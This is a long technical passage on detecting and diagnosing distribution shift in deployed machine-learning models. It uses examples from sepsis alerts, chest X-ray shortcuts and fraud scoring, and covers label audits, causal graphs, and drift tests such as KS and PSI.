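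One training method makes a model's internal features hard to tell apart between source and target data. In a test on satellite images, it reduced the part of the accuracy drop due to the shift in features. But the part due to a changed relation between features and outcome grew, and the model did no better on the target than one with ordinary training. A drift monitor on those features would have shown a smaller shift even though accuracy had not improved.

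The auxiliary classifier has to be flexible enough. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), which uses a related technique to measure concept shift, constructed a pure covariate shift that its linear classifiers misclassified as concept shift. More flexible classifiers removed the false signal.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) splits a change in a metric into a part due to label shift (a change in class frequencies) and a part due to concept shift. It classifies an alarm as concept-driven if the concept part makes up at least half of the change. This can suppress alarms caused by label shift, but it can't detect a concept shift that leaves the metric unchanged.

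### Sepsis alerts during the Covid-19 pandemic

Hospitals use software to warn staff of patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records. The University of Michigan Hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because it was producing spurious alerts. The pandemic had changed the patient population and, with it, the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before Covid-19, fever in a hospital patient was a fairly good sign of a bacterial infection, but now many patients had fever from a virus.

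So concept shift was only part of the problem. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong et al., 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic began, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This was an input change, and some of the additional alerts may have been correct.

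A monitor without labels would have detected the rise in alerts immediately, but it could not have distinguished an increase in sepsis from an increase in viral fevers. In the first case the hospital needs more staff to answer the alerts, and in the second it should recalibrate the model or turn it off. Identifying the cause requires the patients' diagnoses, which are labels.

The rise in alerts was also partly luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital sees 100 patients with fever a week, 20 of whom have bacterial sepsis. If 100 Covid-19 patients with fever join them, the share with bacterial sepsis falls to 10%, and the number of fevers doubles, which is easy to notice. Suppose instead that there are 80 Covid-19 patients, and that distancing measures reduce the bacterial cases from 20 to 10 and the other fevers from 80 to 10. The hospital still sees 100 fevers a week, 10 of them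 with bacterial sepsis. If the other measurements also looked alike, this would be case 3, and a label-free monitor would detect no change even though the share with bacterial sepsis had again fallen to 10%.

The model also performed substantially worse in use than its vendor had claimed, according to an evaluation cited by Cai and colleagues, so its performance before the pandemic was not a good benchmark.

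### Predictions that change the outcomes

A model can also cause concept shift. Suppose a hospital's model gives 200 patients a 30% risk of readmission, and nurses phone these patients after they go home. If the calls prevent half of the readmissions, 30 patients are readmitted instead of 60, and the model appears to overestimate their risk by a factor of two. Researchers call such predictions performative, because acting on them changes the outcomes they predict. The inputs look the same as before, so a monitor without labels cannot detect the change.

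Even labels are not enough here, because the hospital would also record 30 readmissions if the patients' underlying risk had fallen to 15% and the calls had no effect. The model would then be out of date, whereas it is working as intended if the calls are preventing readmissions. If the hospital retrains on these records while the calls are working, the new model will rate the same patients as low risk, the nurses will stop calling, and readmissions will rise again.

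Checking the model only on untreated patients, though an obvious remedy, can inflate the false-alarm rate, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) warn in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions*. Untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risk, and clinicians change whom they treat as their trust in the model changes. The paper shows that valid monitoring is still possible if it compares performance among patients with similar characteristics and one of two conditions holds. Either treatment decisions are unrelated to what would have happened without treatment, given those characteristics, or any bias in the decisions stays constant over time. Neither condition is certain in practice, since doctors notice things that the records leave out. Withholding the prediction from a few randomly chosen patients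 would avoid the problem, but this is acceptable only where the benefit of acting on the prediction is in doubt.

### Auditing a random sample

Where outcomes don't depend on the model, the remedy for the blind spot is to label a random sample of deployment cases. A few hundred are often enough. Let $p_0$ be the error rate under the null hypothesis and $p_1$ the rate that the audit should detect. For a one-sided test the required number of labels is approximately

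$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, $1-\beta$ is the power, and $z_u$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $u$. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, these values are 1.645 and 0.842. To distinguish the hospital's usual 6% from the 10.5% of case 3, we get

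$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.2375 + 0.842 \times 0.3066}{0.045}\right)^2 \approx 208.$$

The 208 readings are about 2% of the 10,000 scans between reviews. The hospital would raise an alarm if at least 19 of them were wrong. Under the exact binomial distribution, this rule has a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and power of 77%, which is slightly below the target because the formula is an approximation.

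This audit tests for any increase over 6%, but the hospital tolerates an increase of 2 points. Showing that the error rate is above the 8% ceiling requires setting $p_0$ to 8%, which raises the number of labels needed to detect case 3 to 794. Case 2, with an error rate of 10%, needs about 1,220. The number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and $p_0$, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it. The calculations also treat the 6% as known exactly and assume a single test. A hospital that wants to check after every new label needs a method for continuous tracking.

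The audit must sample at random from all cases. A bank that investigates only the transactions its model flags will learn how many flags are correct, but nothing about the frauds the model misses. The labels must also follow the current definition of the outcome. If the doctors in case 3 have revised a diagnostic criterion and the auditors still use the old one, the audit will yield 6% and miss the problem. An audit is also only as recent as its labels, so it works better for scans, which a radiologist can reread within days, than for loans, whose outcomes take longer to appear.

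## Using causal graphs to predict which shifts will raise error

An audit detects a harmful shift only after the model has made the extra errors. A team that knows how its data arise can list many of the dangerous changes before deployment. It can record this knowledge in a causal graph. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from $A$ to $B$ means that setting $A$ to a different value, with all other variables held fixed, would change the distribution of $B$. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes, and the product of all the mechanisms is the joint distribution of the data. A distribution shift is a change in one or more mechanisms.

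*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) uses a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra node $S$ for each mechanism that may differ between sites or periods. An arrow runs from each $S$ to the variable that its mechanism generates. Whoever draws the diagram needs to know which mechanisms may change, but not how they will change.

### The scanner as a shortcut

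In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to identify which department at Mount Sinai Hospital had taken a portable chest X-ray. The network was right on all 6,254 test images. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images in inverted colours with distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common in X-rays from the wards (41.1%) than in those from the emergency department (32.8%). A model meant to detect pneumonia can therefore gain accuracy by recognizing the scanner, the kind of cue researchers call a shortcut.

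To draw the graph, the team has to decide which way the arrows point. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label could have been different if somebody had edited the image beforehand. The outline of a tumour that a radiologist draws on a scan could have been, so the image causes the outline. A biopsy result could not, so the disease causes the image. Pneumonia, understood as the patient's actual condition, is like the biopsy result. Suppose also that doctors admit the sicker patients to the wards, that each department has its own scanner, and that each scanner leaves its own marks on the image. The graph is

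$$\text{lung findings} \leftarrow \text{pneumonia} \rightarrow \text{department} \rightarrow \text{scanner} \rightarrow \text{marks}.$$

The hospital may move or replace its scanners, so the team adds $S \rightarrow \text{scanner}$.

### Checking stability with d-separation

A prediction is stable if the outcome is independent of $S$ given the model's features. The relation between features and outcome is then the same at every site, even if the marked mechanism differs between sites. We can check this independence on the graph with a rule called d-separation.

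A path is any sequence of nodes joined by arrows, whichever way the arrows point. A collider is a node where two arrows of the path meet head to head, like $B$ in $A \rightarrow B \leftarrow C$. Two conditions close a path:

- it contains a node that is not a collider and whose value we know;
- it contains a collider, and we know neither its value nor the value of anything it causes, directly or indirectly.

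If every path between two variables is closed, the variables are d-separated, and therefore independent given what we know. The condition about colliders is less obvious. Castro and colleagues give the example of damage to skin cells, which both sunlight and genetic predisposition can cause. The two causes are unrelated in the population. But if we know that somebody has the damage and has avoided the sun, a genetic cause becomes more likely, so knowing the common effect makes its causes dependent.

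In the X-ray graph, the only path between $S$ and pneumonia is

$$S \rightarrow \text{scanner} \leftarrow \text{department} \leftarrow \text{pneumonia},$$

and the scanner is a collider on it. If the model uses only the lung findings, the path is closed and the prediction is stable. If the model also uses the marks, it knows an effect of the scanner, which opens the path. This makes sense, since a mark from the emergency scanner is evidence about pneumonia only as long as that scanner stays in the emergency department.

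The team can repeat the check with $S$ pointing at each variable in turn, which gives a list of the changes to worry about.

| What may change | Example | Model using lungs and marks | Model using lungs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common pneumonia is | A winter outbreak | Unstable | Unstable |
| How pneumonia looks in the lungs | A new pathogen | Unstable | Unstable |
| Which patients doctors admit | Stricter admission rules | Unstable | Stable |
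| Which scanner each department uses | The departments swap scanners | Unstable | Stable |
| Which marks each scanner leaves | A software update | Unstable | Stable |

In the tumour-outlining example, by contrast, if the patients' age mix changes, the graph is $S \rightarrow \text{anatomy} \rightarrow \text{image} \rightarrow \text{outline}$. The model conditions on the image, which is not a collider, so the path is closed and the prediction is stable. Castro and colleagues call this a population shift and note that a predictor estimated in one population is equally valid in the other if the training data cover the new population and the model is not too simple. The model's error can still rise if the new patients' tumours are harder to outline, as in case 2 of the hospital example, because stability removes only the part of a performance drop that comes from changed outcomes.

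Case 3, in which doctors revise a diagnostic criterion, is what Castro and colleagues call annotation shift, where $S$ points at the label. In that case, no choice of features makes the prediction stable, and the team may have to relabel some of the data.

Other features predict the outcome because they help cause it. If age affects the risk of pneumonia and the model receives age, the prediction stays stable when the age mix changes. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* argues against forcing a model to be independent of such a feature, so a team should not treat age like the scanner's marks.

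### What the shortcut gains and costs

An unstable prediction doesn't always get worse. In this invented example, half of the X-rays come from the wards, where 40% of patients have pneumonia, and half from the emergency department, where 10% do. Lung findings appear in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it.

A model that uses only the lung findings gets 20% of cases wrong. A model that also recognizes the scanner gets 15% wrong overall. On ward images, it follows the lung findings and gets 20% wrong. Even among emergency patients with lung findings, only 8 in 26 have pneumonia, so the model answers "no pneumonia" for every emergency image and gets 10% wrong.

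| | Model using lungs and marks | Model using lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 15% | 20% |
| Each department uses the other's scanner for half its X-rays | 22.5% | 20% |
| The departments swap scanners completely | 30% | 20% |
| Admission rules separate patients better (50% and 0% have pneumonia) | 10% | 20% |

After the swap, the model with the shortcut misses every case of pneumonia on the wards. With a tolerance of 2 points, the change becomes harmful once about 13% of each department's X-rays come from the other scanner. The stable model is the better choice only when that share exceeds a third.

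A monitor that checks one feature at a time would miss the swap, because each scanner still produces half of the X-rays and lung findings still appear in 35% of them. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) calls this provenance shift, in which the link between data source and label changes, and this can happen while the frequencies of both stay the same. The team can see from the graph what else to monitor. A weekly count of X-rays by department and scanner needs no labels and would reveal the swap within a week.

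Zech and colleagues produced the same trade-off with real X-rays. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both halves had the same rate, the model's AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the training sources and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the confidence intervals are wide, but the gap when the rates differed is too large to be chance.

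It is hard to build a model that uses only the lungs. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Covid-19 models still learned cues specific to the data source after the X-rays were cropped to the lungs. One explanation the paper considers is that staff used one machine only in a dedicated Covid-19 ward. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a new hospital system, and training on hospitals from a single region did not prevent the loss. Cropping X-rays to the lungs is therefore poor evidence that a model belongs in the stable column.

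### Using an unstable feature safely

Removing every unstable feature can leave a model with no inputs. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria describe a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records omit, raises the risk of lung cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. The prescription policy differs between hospitals, so $S$ points to aspirin. If the model uses aspirin, conditioning on it opens the path $\text{cancer} \leftarrow \text{smoking} \rightarrow \text{aspirin} \leftarrow S$. If the model uses only chest pain, conditioning on it opens $\text{cancer} \rightarrow \text{pain} \leftarrow \text{aspirin} \leftarrow S$. Only the empty feature set is stable.

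Their solution, the surgery estimator, computes the prediction for a hypothetical world in which each patient's aspirin use is as recorded but doctors' policy did not determine it. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into aspirin. The probability of cancer is then proportional to

$$P(\text{cancer}) \, P(\text{pain} \mid \text{cancer}, \text{aspirin}).$$

Both factors are the same in every hospital, and the model can still take into account that aspirin may be hiding the pain.

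In simulations, the surgery estimator stayed accurate as the policy moved away from the training data, while the error of ordinary regression grew quickly. Close to the training data, ordinary regression was more accurate. In the only test on real data, a forecast of bicycle rentals in a season left out of training, the researchers had to guess the graph. The surgery estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight comparisons and the highest in two.

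### Worst-case risk under a chosen shift

The graph identifies the mechanisms that could do harm, but not how much. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, estimate this from the labeled source data alone. The team chooses variables $M$ whose mechanism may change and variables $Z$ whose distribution stays fixed. The method then searches for the subset of cases with the highest average loss that contains the same share $\rho$ of cases at every value of $Z$:

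$$R_{\text{worst}}(\rho) = \max_{h}\; \frac{1}{\rho}\, E\big[h(M,Z)\,\mu(M,Z)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\big[h(M,Z) \mid Z\big] = \rho.$$

Here $\mu(M,Z)$ is the expected loss given $M$ and $Z$, and $h$ is the fraction, between 0 and 1, of cases of each kind to keep. A smaller $\rho$ allows a larger shift, because the probability of any value of $M$ given $Z$ can rise by a factor of at most $1/\rho$.

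For the X-ray model with the shortcut, $M$ is the scanner and $Z$ is whether the patient has pneumonia. The figures are per 1,000 X-rays, with $\rho = 0.5$.

| Pneumonia | Scanner | X-rays | Errors | X-rays kept | Errors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ward | 200 | 40 | 75 | 15 |
| Yes | Emergency | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| No | Ward | 300 | 60 | 300 | 60 |
| No | Emergency | 450 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
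| Total | | 1,000 | 150 | 500 | 125 |

The worst-case error rate is 25%, compared with 15% on the source, and a quarter of the patients still have pneumonia. At $\rho = 0.25$, just large enough to include the complete swap, the worst-case error rate is 36%, compared with 30% for the swap itself.

With more variables, the team has to estimate $\mu$. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria fit one machine-learning model for $\mu$ and another for the threshold above which to keep a case. They then correct the result with the actual losses on cases they did not use to fit the models. If both models are accurate enough, the method gives valid confidence intervals.

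One test of the method used a model that diagnoses sepsis in emergency patients, and let the rate at which doctors order a laboratory test vary while demographics and disease stayed fixed. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data and for 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The worst-case subset with an ordering rate of 23% contained 39% of the cases, and its estimated accuracy was close to the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital. Accuracy fell only slightly even though the ordering rate had roughly doubled. The model did worst where doctors tested widely instead of selectively, and users could be warned of this. The close match between estimated and actual accuracy is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison between two hospitals in the same network.

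The method only reweights existing cases, so it can't evaluate a scanner that isn't in the source data. It also needs a realistic limit on the size of the shift. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) shows that without a limit, the worst case for a change in testing rates is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. In the X-ray example, the equivalent would be a hospital that uses an emergency scanner for all patients with pneumonia and a ward scanner for everybody else, which would give an error rate of 40%.

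### Attributing a drop to single mechanisms

Once the error has risen and some target labels are available, the graph can help to find the cause. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the rise among all the mechanisms of the graph, which is finer than the split into an input part and an outcome part. Let $R(A)$ be the risk if the mechanisms in the set $A$ take their target form and all the others keep their source form. The share of the rise due to mechanism $d$, out of the set $C$ of all mechanisms, is

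$$\text{Attr}(d) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{A \subseteq C \setminus \{d\}} \binom{|C|-1}{|A|}^{-1} \big[R(A \cup \{d\}) - R(A)\big].$$

This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. It averages the effect of changing $d$ over all the orders in which the mechanisms could change.

In the hospital example, error rises 7.5 points when cases 2 and 3 happen together. If the mix of scans changes first, the split is the one from the first section, with 4 points for the mix and 3.5 for the errors. If the errors change first, they add 4.5 points and the mix adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives 3.5 points for the mix and 4 for the errors, and averages like these always sum to the whole rise. With six mechanisms, there are 64 combinations to evaluate. Nobody has data from most of them, so Zhang and colleagues reweight the source cases using classifiers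 trained to tell source from target.

The main test of the method used a model trained on intensive-care patients from the US Midwest to predict death, then applied to 250 patients from the South. Some of the older patients had been deliberately removed from the training data. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the age distribution. Adding older patients from the Midwest and retraining reduced the rise by 36.6%, which was better than retraining on the 250 southern patients or on the Midwestern and southern samples combined. In a test on tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to the images and little to the relation between image and diagnosis.

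The correct attribution of a rise in error depends on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give two simple models, one in which $X$ causes $Y$ and one in which $Y$ causes $X$. If the mean of the cause shifts by the same amount in each, a linear predictor's error rises equally in both. But the rise should be attributed entirely to $X$ in the first model and entirely to $Y$ in the second. With the wrong graph, the method attributes error to mechanisms that haven't changed.

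*ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain changes in a model's predictions rather than in its errors. It works with the probabilities of reaching each branch of a decision tree, so it doesn't need a causal graph of the patients. But as with the sepsis alerts during the pandemic, a change in predictions doesn't necessarily mean that the model has got worse.

### When the graph is wrong

Two graphs can fit the same data but differ on which shifts will raise error. The X-ray graph has an arrow from pneumonia to department, on the assumption that pneumonia leads to admission. If patients often catch pneumonia on the ward instead, the arrow should be reversed. Both graphs imply the same independences, so data on these five variables can't show which is right. If the hospital admits more patients, the lungs-only model is stable under the original graph but unstable under the reversed one,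 because the path $S \rightarrow \text{department} \rightarrow \text{pneumonia}$ is open. To choose between the graphs, the team needs to know how many patients had pneumonia on arrival.

The source data can show that some graphs are wrong. The X-ray graph implies that lung findings are equally common on both scanners among patients with pneumonia. If one scanner shows the findings less clearly, the graph needs an arrow from scanner to lung findings, and even the lungs-only model becomes unstable. The labels also need checking. Zech and colleagues took theirs from radiologists' reports, and Castro and colleagues warn that the causal direction between image and label is unclear in such cases, because a radiologist may rely on blood tests as well as the image.

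Even a correct graph does not guarantee that a stable model will be more accurate than one that uses every feature. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 tabular prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. On every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models that used only causes of the outcome, both in the training domain and in new ones. Stable features need not be causes, since lung findings are an effect of pneumonia but remain stable when the scanner changes. Still, the result suggests that natural shifts are often too small for dropping a useful feature to improve accuracy.

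The most serious weakness of this method is that the team can fail to mark a mechanism that changes. Leaving out an $S$ assumes that the mechanism will never change, but marking every mechanism makes every prediction unstable and therefore useless to the team. Teams can easily overlook the process of recording data. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) examines changes in when clinicians record information and what they record. As in the music-streaming example, these changes alter both the recorded inputs and their relation to the outcome, even if the patients stay the same. A graph with only the patients' true measurements would contain no mechanism for this. A random audit of labels doesn't depend on the graph, so it can detect harm from a mechanism that the team forgot.

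## Why large data streams raise alarms for trivial shifts

Labels for an audit cost money, so teams often also run automatic tests on the inputs. The usual setup compares each feature of the deployment data with the source data using a two-sample test and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below 0.05. This test detects smaller changes as more data arrive, and in a stream of millions of records it detects changes far too small to affect the model.

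### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The most common such test for a numerical feature is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For each value $z$, it compares the share of source cases at or below $z$ with the share of target cases at or below $z$. The test statistic $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares. For example, if 50% of last year's payments were \$40 or less and 51% of today's are, $D$ is at least 0.01.

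With $n$ source cases and $m$ target cases, the gap is significant at level $\alpha$ if

$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

The first factor is 1.358 at the 5% level. The second factor shrinks as the samples grow, because each observed share gets closer to the true one. For gaps well above the significance limit, the p-value is about $2\exp\left(-2D^2\,nm/(n+m)\right)$, so it falls exponentially as both samples grow.

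| Cases on each side | Smallest significant gap | p-value of a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | above 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.0061 | 0.00009 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | $7 \times 10^{-44}$ |

The gap in the last column is the same in every row. With a million cases on each side, the test correctly detects a difference, since no two periods of real data have exactly the same distribution. The difference is statistically significant, but it matters for monitoring only if the shift is harmful.

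Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, compared the age, sex and cancer type of patients in a US national cancer registry between pairs of years. A chi-square test, the standard two-sample test for categories, found significant differences for most pairs, even after correction for the number of comparisons. But Cramér's V, which measures the size of a difference from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.09. Between 2015 and 2016, the share of men among about 285,000 patients a year rose by half a percentage point. Their counts give a p-value of about 0.0002 for this change.

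### P-values do not rank shifts by harm

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example monitors the brightness of its scans. Within each type, brightness follows a bell curve, and type B scans are on average one standard deviation brighter than type A scans. In case 1, the harmless one, the new scanner brightens every image by half a standard deviation. In case 2, the harmful one, type B rises from 10% to 30% of scans.

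The gap in brightness is 0.190 in case 1 and 0.077 in case 2. If the hospital observes exactly these gaps with 1,000 scans on each side, the p-value is $4 \times 10^{-16}$ for case 1, which is harmless, and 0.006 for case 2, which is harmful. An engineer who investigates the smallest p-values first would start with the harmless scanner change. With 10,000 scans on each side, the p-value for case 2 falls to $7 \times 10^{-26}$, although the harm is the same. In case 3 the images don't change, so every p-value is equally likely.

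### Testing many features every day

If a team tests 200 features a day at the 5% level, it can expect ten false alarms a day even when nothing has changed. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.00025. It works even if the features depend on each other. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, separate KS tests on each dimension, with this correction, detected shifts about as well as a single test on all dimensions together.

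The correction limits alarms when there is no shift, but it does little to prevent alarms for trivial shifts. With a million cases on each side, it raises the smallest significant gap only from 0.0019 to 0.0030. In small batches, it greatly reduces the tests' power. With 1,000 cases on each side, the smallest significant gap rises from 0.061 to 0.095, so case 2 no longer raises an alarm if brightness is one of the hospital's 200 features. Repeating the tests every day adds further false alarms, which this correction does not cover.

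### Thresholds on the size of a shift

One alternative is to ignore the p-value and raise an alarm only when the shift itself is large. Banks do this with the population stability index (PSI). They sort cases into $B$ bins, such as bands of credit scores, and compute

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} (q_j - p_j)\,\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j},$$

where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of source and target cases in bin $j$. The customary rule, which Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace to a 1994 book by Lewis, is that a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 needs investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean that the model has to be rebuilt. They point out that the rule ignores sampling variability and doesn't correspond to any defined size of shift.

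Two other measures are common. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values have to move to turn one distribution into the other, in the units of the feature. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares each distribution with the average of the two. It runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike the PSI, stays finite when a bin is empty. For the hospital's brightness readings, the four measures are approximately:

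| | Case 1 (new scanner) | Case 2 (more type B) |
|---|---|---|
| KS gap | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| PSI with ten bins | 0.22 | under 0.04 |
| Wasserstein distance, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Rise in error rate | 0 | 4 points |

Under the customary PSI rule, the hospital would investigate the harmless scanner and take no action on the harmful change in the mix of scans. The other measures have the same problem, because any threshold low enough to flag case 2 also flags case 1. These thresholds prevent alarms for tiny changes in large samples, but they don't separate harmful shifts from harmless ones.

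The PSI also depends on the bins and the sample size. If the hospital records the type of each scan and uses the two types as bins, the PSI in case 2 is 0.27, above the upper threshold. Small samples inflate the PSI even when nothing has changed. If the source shares are known exactly, the PSI of $n$ unshifted cases in $B$ bins averages roughly $(B-1)/n$, or 0.18 for 50 cases in ten bins. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 23.6% of such samples had a PSI of 0.25 or more. With five bins the share was 2.3%, and with 200 cases it was practically zero.

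They also simulated a shift with a true index of 0.1. With ten bins, 55% of samples of 50 cases reached the 0.25 threshold, but only 0.03% of samples of 500 did. They regard the second result as a failure to detect a moderate shift, but a large sample gives an estimate near the true value, which is below the threshold. Whether the missing alarm is a mistake depends on how much harm the shift does, which the index does not measure.

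Some statisticians would replace the PSI's fixed thresholds with critical values. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that critical values fall as the sample grows and rise with the number of bins. Using them corrects the excess of alarms in small samples, but in large samples trivial shifts raise alarms again. With ten bins and a million cases, the 5% critical value is about 0.000017.

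Lu and colleagues recommend the population stability index for large medical datasets because it is insensitive to trivial differences. They report an index of 2.96 for the change in patients' ages between 2000 and 2016, but they used percentages instead of proportions, which multiplies the index by 100. With proportions, it is about 0.03, well under the 0.10 threshold, even though the share of patients aged 65 to 69 rose from 13.6% to 16.5%.

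### Testing whether a shift exceeds a margin

A margin test has the null hypothesis that the shift is no larger than a margin chosen in advance, and it raises an alarm only if the data give strong evidence that the shift is larger. The team can run this test by computing a confidence interval for the size of the shift and raising an alarm only if the whole interval lies above the margin. In the payments example, with a million cases on each side, the interval for the KS gap runs from about 0.008 to 0.012, so a margin of 0.05 gives no alarm.

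Sift, which scores online transactions for fraud, built a check of this kind for launching new versions of its model (Dadok, 2018, *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*). Its customers block or review every transaction above a score threshold they choose, so a new model can disrupt their work even if it is more accurate. The check estimates the relative change in the share of transactions above each threshold, and flags a threshold only if the whole confidence interval lies outside an accepted range. Sift uses relative changes because a rise from 20% to 21% gives a review team 5% more work, while a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% triples it.

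The margin is hard to choose. If a feature divides cases into groups with known error rates, the margin follows from how much extra total error is tolerable. At the hospital, each additional percentage point of type B scans raises the total error by 0.2 points, as long as the error on each type stays the same. A tolerance of 2 points therefore allows the share of type B to rise by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. In case 2, about 30% of a batch of 1,000 scans would be type B, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 33%. The whole interval is above 20%, so the hospital would raise an alarm. A rise from 10% to 10.5% in a million scans would be highly significant in a two-sample test, but it is well within the margin. Potgieter and colleagues give a similar bound on how far a bank's overall default rate can move when the borrowers in each risk category shift by a limited amount.

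The population resemblance statistic, $\sum_j (q_j - p_j)^2/p_j$, is the basis of a margin test that allows the share of each category to change by up to $\delta$. The test uses the statistic's distribution under the worst shift within that margin. Adding a second margin, twice as large in the published examples, gives three outcomes: continue, monitor more closely, or rebuild the model. The settings in those examples give at most a 5% chance of a rebuild for a shift at the smaller margin and about a 90% chance of at least closer monitoring for a shift at the larger one.

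But they recommend setting the margin $\delta$ to a fixed multiple of the standard error of a category's share, which shrinks as the sample grows. With their settings, the smaller margin is 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers in five categories, and 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in twenty. For a million borrowers in twenty categories it would be 0.015 points, and the test would again flag trivial changes. A team with a large stream should base the margin on the harm it can tolerate and keep that margin the same at any sample size.

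Most features have no known relation to the model's error, so their margins are guesses. A margin of 0.10 on the KS gap for brightness would prevent the alarm in case 2 and still flag case 1. A margin test also needs a large sample to confirm a shift only slightly larger than the margin.

### Smaller samples

Using less data is a simple way to make a test less sensitive. If the team draws 1,000 cases at random from each side every day, a true gap of 0.01 raises an alarm on little more than 5% of days, which is the rate with no shift. The sample size then implicitly sets how large a shift must be to raise an alarm. With 1,000 scans on each side, the KS test would detect case 2 at least three times in four. With 300, it would usually miss case 2 but still detect the harmless scanner almost every time.

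Rabanser and colleagues' results show how much power a shift test can lose when it uses a smaller sample. Their best method applied KS tests to the classifier's output probabilities. When they removed some of the images of one class, it detected the change in 70% of trials with 10,000 images and in 33% with 500.

It is better to limit only the deployment sample. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, note that two-sample methods perform worse if they use only part of the source data. With 1,000 deployment cases, the smallest significant KS gap is 0.061 if the source sample also has 1,000 cases, and 0.043 if it has a million. The larger source sample takes more computing time. Bar-Shalom and colleagues avoid this problem with a method whose running time during deployment does not depend on the size of the source.

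### Thresholds from past periods

A team can also set the threshold from its own history, using the largest distance between the source and any past week in which a label audit found no harmful rise in error. If there are 52 such weeks and the current week is harmless and comparable with them, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 53. This allows for ordinary weekly variation, which the KS test treats as evidence of a shift. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) similarly proposes adapting the significance level to each dataset, because the same tests behave differently on different data.

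But the threshold will be at least as large as the largest harmless shift in the history. If the hospital replaced its scanner during the year and an audit found the error rate unchanged, the threshold on the KS gap for brightness would rise to at least 0.19, and case 2, with a gap of 0.077, would raise no alarm. Also, if the classifier was already doing worse in some past weeks and the audits were too small to show it, harmful shifts of the same size will raise no alarm.

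### Kamulete's test for adverse shifts

A two-sample test raises an alarm even if the new data are easier for the model than the old. In *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, Kamulete (2022) instead proposes a one-sided test whose null hypothesis is that the target sample is not substantively worse than the source sample. The team defines "worse" by choosing an outlier score, which is higher for more unusual or more difficult cases. The score could be a case's distance from the source data or the model's uncertainty about it.

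For any threshold on the score, the contamination rate is the share of cases above it. The test compares the contamination rates of the two samples over all thresholds and gives more weight to the high ones, so that a change among ordinary cases counts for little. Let $u$ be the share of source cases above a threshold, and $v(u)$ the share of target cases above the same threshold. One statistic of this form is

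$$T = \int_0^1 (1-u)^2\, v(u)\, du.$$

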